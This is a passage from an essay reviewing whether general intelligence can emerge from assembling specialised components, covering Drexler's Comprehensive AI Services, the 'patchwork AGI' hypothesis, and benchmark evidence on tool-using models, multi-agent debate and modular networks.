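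Magnus Vinding argues in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017) that intelligence is "tools all the way down", with no core at all. He counts DNA, brain structures and software as tools, along with hammers. He argues that upright walking, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that can absorb culture together allowed humans to dominate other animals. Progress then came from advances that made one another possible. For instance, better materials helped people harness more energy, which helped them acquire more knowledge and make better materials.

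Vinding compares measures of intelligence to a country's GDP, a single, informative number that results from many causes, not one part of the economy. If he is right, specialised AI parts aren't held back by a single missing ability, and a collection of them could become more capable as several abilities improved together.

But Vinding uses "tool" so broadly that his view doesn't indicate which tools matter most for open-endedness. Vocal cords and number words are both tools in his sense, even though number words help people count sheep, money and seats in a hall, and signers don't need vocal cords at all. Someone can agree with him that there is no single "intelligence thing" and still think a few tools account for much of the range of human problem-solving.

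### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler worked out the most detailed version of the assembly idea, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He proposed that a collection of AI services could be generally intelligent even if no single service was. The collection would include services that coordinate others and services that develop new ones as needed.

Drexler's model is the human organisation. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, engineers and people who deal with customers, and would gain little by merging their daily work. Its managers need to know only a small part of what each specialist knows. Drexler expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalising on that scale would mean.

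He also cites a translation network from 2017 that contained thousands of small sub-networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The sub-networks started out alike, but during training they specialised in different features of grammar and meaning. This shows that specialisation can arise without anyone planning it. However, the sub-networks learned together with the managing component, so the network did not have to connect parts that had developed separately.

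Drexler suggests using numbers to match tasks to services. A network can represent a task as a list of numbers that reflects, for example, whether the task involves vision or planning, what kind of output it needs and how quickly. It can represent each service in the same way, so that suitable services end up close to the task. One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' distances from zero. Real lists can have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works.

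| Item | List | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task | (3, 4) | |
| Service A | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Service B | (4, −3) | (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0 |

The system would send the task to service A. By 2017, an algorithm could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million lists in a few milliseconds, so the method can handle very large numbers of services.

Drexler pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, it passes to a second layer of services, which can train a new system for it, though this takes longer and requires data. A third layer, slower and broader still, does AI research and can look for new designs and training methods.

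This does address the problem of unforeseen tasks. The matching method helps a system find the right part for a well-defined task, but it helps less with defining the task. "Why is the painting cracking?" has no close match among the museum's ten parts, so something first has to turn it into questions about humidity or vibration. Drexler assigns that job to coordinating services, but a service that can break down any question on any subject is itself open-ended, or close to it.

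Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in his model means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. A complete set of services would therefore be general by definition. It is uncertain whether developers can build a complete set by adding narrow services, or have to build something general early on to coordinate them.

### General models came first

In 2020, Ngo distinguished two approaches to developing AI. In a task-based approach, developers train a system for each task, much as engineers had to design a separate device for each use of electricity. In a generalisation-based approach, they train a system on some tasks and it then does well on others with little or no further training. His main AI examples of the second approach were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could then do many other language tasks. His other example was humans, who evolved to live as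 foragers and went on to run companies.

Ngo thought the task-based approach could go far where training data were plentiful. But nobody can give a system millions of practice runs at being a chief executive, a job that involves long-term decisions and many kinds of information. He doubted Drexler's expectation that task-based methods would scale to such work.

Drexler revisited his model in 2023, after language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. He thought its abstract picture of AI as an expanding set of services still fitted well. But he had expected specialised systems to provide those services, and now one general technology was translating, writing code and answering medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened, but didn't destroy, his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. It also suggested that general agents might be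 easier to build than he had believed.

He also concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can specialise a language model with extra training or just suitable instructions. He still expected the most advanced systems to consist of several models, with the most versatile ones interpreting what people want and directing the rest.

Developers first trained a general model on public language and then made specialists out of it, rather than reaching broad ability by connecting many narrow programs. This doesn't prove that connecting narrow programs couldn't have worked, but the success of today's assembled systems is weak evidence that it could, because many of their parts were general to begin with.

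### A patchwork of agents

The most recent version of the assembly idea, the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, has this feature. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. It argues that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, even though no single agent is that capable.

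Their example is a financial report:

1. Agent A takes on the job and asks agent B to find market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone, mainly because each member has different tools. A single current language model that can search the web, read documents and run code could do all four jobs. Agent A also has to know at the outset that a financial report needs news, figures and trends, so it alone chooses the subproblems.

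Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour a patchwork of specialised agents. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and many specialists will find a market. The agents also need standard ways to communicate, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Both rely heavily on descriptions in ordinary language, arranged in a fixed format. These standards come close to the shared language in the link-counting example because an agent can read what an unfamiliar tool does and decide whether to use it, but they work only because the agents can already read.

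A patchwork might become general gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduced a smarter program for dividing up and assigning tasks. Such a sudden change would support the general-tools argument, since only the organiser would have improved. The researchers also think agents might manage without a central organiser, by finding or buying one another's skills. In either case, nobody may notice at first that the network has become general. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.

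People could also be parts of the patchwork. The researchers admit that this could make the idea trivial, since a network that includes people can obviously do what people do. They would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the people did only narrow jobs while the AI agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

The hypothesis is mainly a warning about safety, and it may be right even if the assembly argument is wrong. A network of fairly general agents could reach a higher level together, as a team of competent people can. That wouldn't show that chess programs and route planners would become open-ended if they shared a language. Some of the agents may be copies of one model, and would then share much more than a language.

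### Which premises fit the evidence on humans?

| Premise | Relevant evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The brain consists largely of specialised systems | Language and physical reasoning use separate brain areas, but the multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task | Partial |
| No single specialised system could handle every problem | Each core knowledge system covers only one domain | Strong |
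| Language pools the systems' results | People with aphasia, and some animals, combine landmarks with the shape of a space | Weak if language has to do it, stronger if it only helps |
| Pooling makes people open-ended | Animals that combine information in this way have not become open-ended | Weak |
| General tools make people open-ended | Counting and written arithmetic extend what people can work out, but people had to be able to invent them | Strong for the growth of human abilities, weak for their origin |
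| Specialised systems without general tools don't become open-ended | No other species has become open-ended, but other species differ from people in more than their tools | Moderate |

The assembly argument is weakest in its middle step, the claim that language does most of the work of combining what the brain's specialised parts produce. If some other process does most of the combining, giving AI parts a common language would copy the wrong feature of the brain.

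Evidence about people can't settle whether AI parts could pool their results in the same way. The systems in a human brain develop together in one body and adapt to one another's signals over years. Programs from different developers have no such history. But engineers can retrain a program to work with another program, while nobody can redesign a brain area.

Human history suggests that general tools are far harder to invent than to learn from others. People took tens of thousands of years to invent writing and place-value numerals, but a child can now learn both within a few years. Developers who train a model on human writing don't have to invent these tools again.

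## How well do AI systems assembled from parts work?

Engineers have built AI systems from parts in several ways, though what counts as a "part" varies widely. The results test the assembly argument more directly than evidence about human brains can.

| Design | What the parts are | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Joined specialists | Separately trained narrow models | Text |
| General model with tools | One general language model, plus programs such as search engines and proof checkers | Text and code |
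| Team of copies | Several copies of one general model, each with its own role | Text |
| Specialised circuits | Groups of units that form inside one network during training | Vectors, or lists of numbers |

Joining specialized systems is the only design that directly tests whether narrow parts can produce open-ended problem-solving. The other designs all start with a network that is already general, or train one as a whole.

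### Joining narrow models with text

One of the oldest and purest tests is Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Each of its parts handled one aspect of speech, such as syllables, words or grammar. The parts posted hypotheses on a shared "blackboard" and built on one another's entries. Hearsay-II could handle spoken questions about a collection of research papers, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but it couldn't take on a new subject unless engineers wrote new parts for it.

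In *Socratic Models* (2022), Andy Zeng and colleagues at Google used ordinary English to pass information between AI models. To caption a photograph, a vision model picked out the words for places and objects that best matched the picture. A language model turned those words into several possible captions, and the vision model chose the one that fitted best. The captions scored well below those of a system trained for captioning, but the same approach could also answer questions about videos and plan simple actions for a robot, all without further training. Most of that range came from the large language model, which wrote the captions, answers and plans. English mainly gave it access to what the vision model had detected.

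HuggingGPT, which Yongliang Shen and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a language model to coordinate the many specialised models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It split a request into tasks, chose a specialist for each from the models' descriptions, ran them and combined the results. With the same specialists available, the system succeeded on about 63% of 130 requests when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was the coordinating model, 16% with a weaker model called Vicuna and 7% with another called Alpaca. The system's ability to use the specialists' skills therefore depended on the coordinating model, as the general-tools argument predicts.

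### A general model with tools

A language model always runs inside a program, often called a harness, that passes it information and carries out its actions. The harness can greatly affect how well the model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. A harness can also let a model do more computation, so better organisation may not explain the whole difference.

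Tools can even be calls to the same model. Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025), in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, gave models four tools: one analysed the question, one recalled similar solved problems, one checked the reasoning so far and one looked for the step where the reasoning had gone wrong. Each tool was a fresh call to the model with special instructions. It received only the information the main call sent it, which makes it close to what Fodor meant by an encapsulated module.

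The researchers also tried a single prompt with a fixed list of reasoning steps for the model to work through. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 50 mathematics problems.

| Model | No help | One prompt listing steps | Separate tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

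On the 2024 AIME, the tools raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 26.7% to 43.3%, close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason. Ebouky and colleagues think separate calls help because the rest of the conversation can't interfere with each operation. But the tools also gave the models extra computation and the option of writing code, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separation contributed. The parts were also just roles for a model that could already perform every operation.

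Lean can reliably check every step of a formal proof, which a language model can't. In 2025, Sumanth Varambally and colleagues built Hilbert, in which a general language model sketches a proof in ordinary mathematical language and divides it into smaller claims. A specialised model tries to prove each claim in Lean, and if Lean rejects the attempts, the general model divides the claim again. The general model therefore works out what to prove, while the specialised model and Lean make its proofs reliable. Hilbert solved 70% of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, whereas the best earlier publicly available system had solved about 13%. The researchers didn't hold computation constant, but a fivefold difference is hard to attribute to computation alone.

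Tools may also make the strengths of AI models less uniform. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated an equivalent of the g factor from AI models' scores on four tests. This factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. Krakauer connects the change to models' growing reliance on tools, but four models are far too few to establish a trend.

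### Many copies of one model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses patients by having one language model play a panel of doctors. Some suggest diagnoses, while others look for weaknesses in them or choose the next question or test. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026) reports the results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases, general physicians with access to reference materials were right 36.1% of the time and MAI-DxO 83.2%. GPT-5, the model used in MAI-DxO, was right 78.9% of the time without the panel. The panel therefore added about 13 correct diagnoses, and GPT-5 itself accounted for most of the lead over the doctors.

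The panel's clearest benefit was lower cost. When the developers made MAI-DxO's budget limits count for more in its decisions, the average cost of tests fell from $5,431 to $1,303 per patient, and it was still right 79.6% of the time. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reports that MAI-DxO cut the cost per case with OpenAI's o3 from $7,850 to $2,397, while accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.9%. The panel also raised the accuracy of models from various companies by an average of 11 percentage points. The smaller gain with GPT-5 may mean that stronger models need this kind of organisation less.

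A team of copies does more computation than one copy answering once, so it may do better even if the discussion is useless. A fairer comparison gives the single model more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In one, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A majority vote on the answers that five copies gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. After the debate, the group was right 71.5% of the time, so the debate made it less accurate.

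Across the studies, multi-agent systems scored on average about four percentage points lower than single models that had repeated attempts or matched resources. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat a single answer, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so these averages may be more negative than those for the field as a whole.

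Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, allowed one model and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required linking several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, and includes only the best team at each token limit.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One model | Best team |
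|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 |

The team won clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason for this pattern. An agent bases its messages on the material it has read, so a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material does. If *Y* is the answer, *C* the material and *M* the message, then I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that used all the material perfectly would therefore do at least as well as any team relying on messages about it.

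Real models don't use material perfectly. When the researchers replaced 70% of its tokens with random ones, a team that worked through the problem in stages did better than a single model. The theoretical argument also assumes that one model could see everything. It doesn't apply when each part has its own source of information, as a vision model and a thermometer do, which is the situation the assembly argument is about.

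Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested that situation with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which had to choose the best of four candidates. All five copies were given the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six other facts favoured the right one, but each copy was given only two of them.

| Arrangement | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One copy that sees all the facts | 92.5% |
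| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Copies that read messages about unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Copies that debate | 18.2% |
| Copies that vote without talking, using about as many tokens as the debate | 1.0% |

The copies could all read and write English, and together they had every fact they needed. They still did worse than guessing because they rarely shared facts the others didn't know. All five copies mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of the debates. Debating beat voting, but so did reading irrelevant messages, probably because those messages made the copies less sure of the wrong candidate. A model that DeepSeek had trained to reason did no better. It was right on all 50 questions when it saw every fact and on none when the facts were split, because 94% of what it wrote was in private notes.

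A shared language allowed the copies to pool their facts, but it wasn't enough to ensure that they did. Better instructions might fix this, for example by telling every copy to list its facts first, but then whoever wrote the instructions would have done the organising.

### Why chains of parts fail

LeCun's calculation about long answers also applies to chains of parts. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently and without correction, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 steps, it is about 0.6%.

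Checking changes this dramatically. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds at first, *d* the share of failures that a checker detects and *r* the chance that a second attempt succeeds. If the checker never rejects correct work, the chance that the step ends up right is:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

The table shows what happens when *p* is 95%.

| Failures detected | Second attempt succeeds | One step | 20 steps |
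|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 36% |
| All | 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 95% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 95% | 99.75% | 95% |

The second row is realistic when a failure comes from a misunderstanding, because the model is likely to repeat the misunderstanding. The system therefore has to detect the failure and also make a second attempt that differs from the first.

Lean detects every invalid step, so a system can prove a claim even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt has only a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success 99.4% of the time, and Lean will identify it. But Lean can't check whether someone has translated the original problem correctly, and most subjects have no comparable way to check answers.

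Another copy of the same model is a much weaker checker. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a round of debate with two probabilities: *a*, that a wrong agent changes to the right answer, and *b*, that a right agent changes to a wrong one. If a share *p* of the agents is right, that share changes by:

(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*

Debate therefore reduces accuracy whenever the starting accuracy *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If debate corrects 30% of wrong answers (*a*) and changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones (*b*), the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. An outside check that blocks changes from right to wrong brings *b* close to zero, and debate then almost always helps. In the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, debate on general knowledge questions ended with every copy agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time, compared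 with 2.4% for five separate answers.

Information can also get lost between steps. Tran and Kiela looked at 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly alone but incorrectly as a team working in stages. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools and similar budgets. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate a patchwork of agents with a financial report, which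 is the kind of task that suits a team.

### Words or vectors?

Most of these systems exchange text, although neural networks compute with vectors. Drexler's *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021) proposed a medium that combines the two. Quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) would keep the structure of language, in which expressions combine into larger ones, but use learned vectors in place of words. The museum's climate program could then send a single vector expressing how dry the air was, how long it had been dry and how certain this was, and link it to another vector representing the room. Drexler suggested that AI systems could build a shared store of knowledge in this form, much as people have with writing.

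Nobody has built such a store on a large scale, but researchers have tested vectors as a way for language models to communicate. As a language model processes text, it keeps a record of the vectors it has computed for each token. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Tianyu Fu and colleagues trained a small network to convert one model's record into a form that another model could use. The receiving model was about three to five percentage points more accurate than when the two models exchanged text, and the exchange took half as long or less. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Jiaru Zou and colleagues let copies of one model share their internal states directly. The copies were more accurate together than when they communicated in text, and they produced over 70% fewer tokens.

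Vectors can therefore preserve information that text loses, but one model can use another's vectors only if the two are compatible. Zou's agents were compatible because they were copies of the same model. Fu's method needs a trained converter for each pair of models in each direction, so ten models would need 90. Models that communicate in English need no converters, and people can read and correct their messages. For parts from different developers, those advantages may outweigh a few points of accuracy.

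Neither experiment shows that a better medium makes narrow parts general, because the parts in both were general language models. But engineers can build systems whose parts exchange vectors, which people can't do.

### Specialists inside one network

A single trained network can also contain specialised parts. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for language units in 18 language models by comparing how units responded to sentences and to invented words, the same comparison used to locate the language network in people. Disabling a small number of these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not. The researchers found units specialised for reasoning or for understanding other people in only some of the models.

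This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier comparison of five models, which found no obvious counterpart to the brain's language network, because the methods answer different questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units that language tasks depend on, but other tasks may depend on them too. A language model receives every problem as text, so damaging its ability to process text should also harm its reasoning. The men with severe aphasia could avoid that difficulty because they could see numbers and patterns.

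The specialised units in a language model also never had to learn a common language, because training adjusted the units and the signals between them at the same time. The J-space study suggests that some of those signals are linked to words, but they are still vectors. The model's generality comes from training the whole network on very varied text, and the units specialise during that training.

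AlKhamissi's group went further in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025) by creating the specialists deliberately. They divided the layers of a language model into four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and trained each module on examples from its own domain before training them all together. Disabling a module mainly harmed performance on the tasks it specialised in, and the divided model performed as well as or better than comparable undivided ones. A general system can therefore consist of specialists without losing its range, but the researchers made these specialists from a model that was already general.
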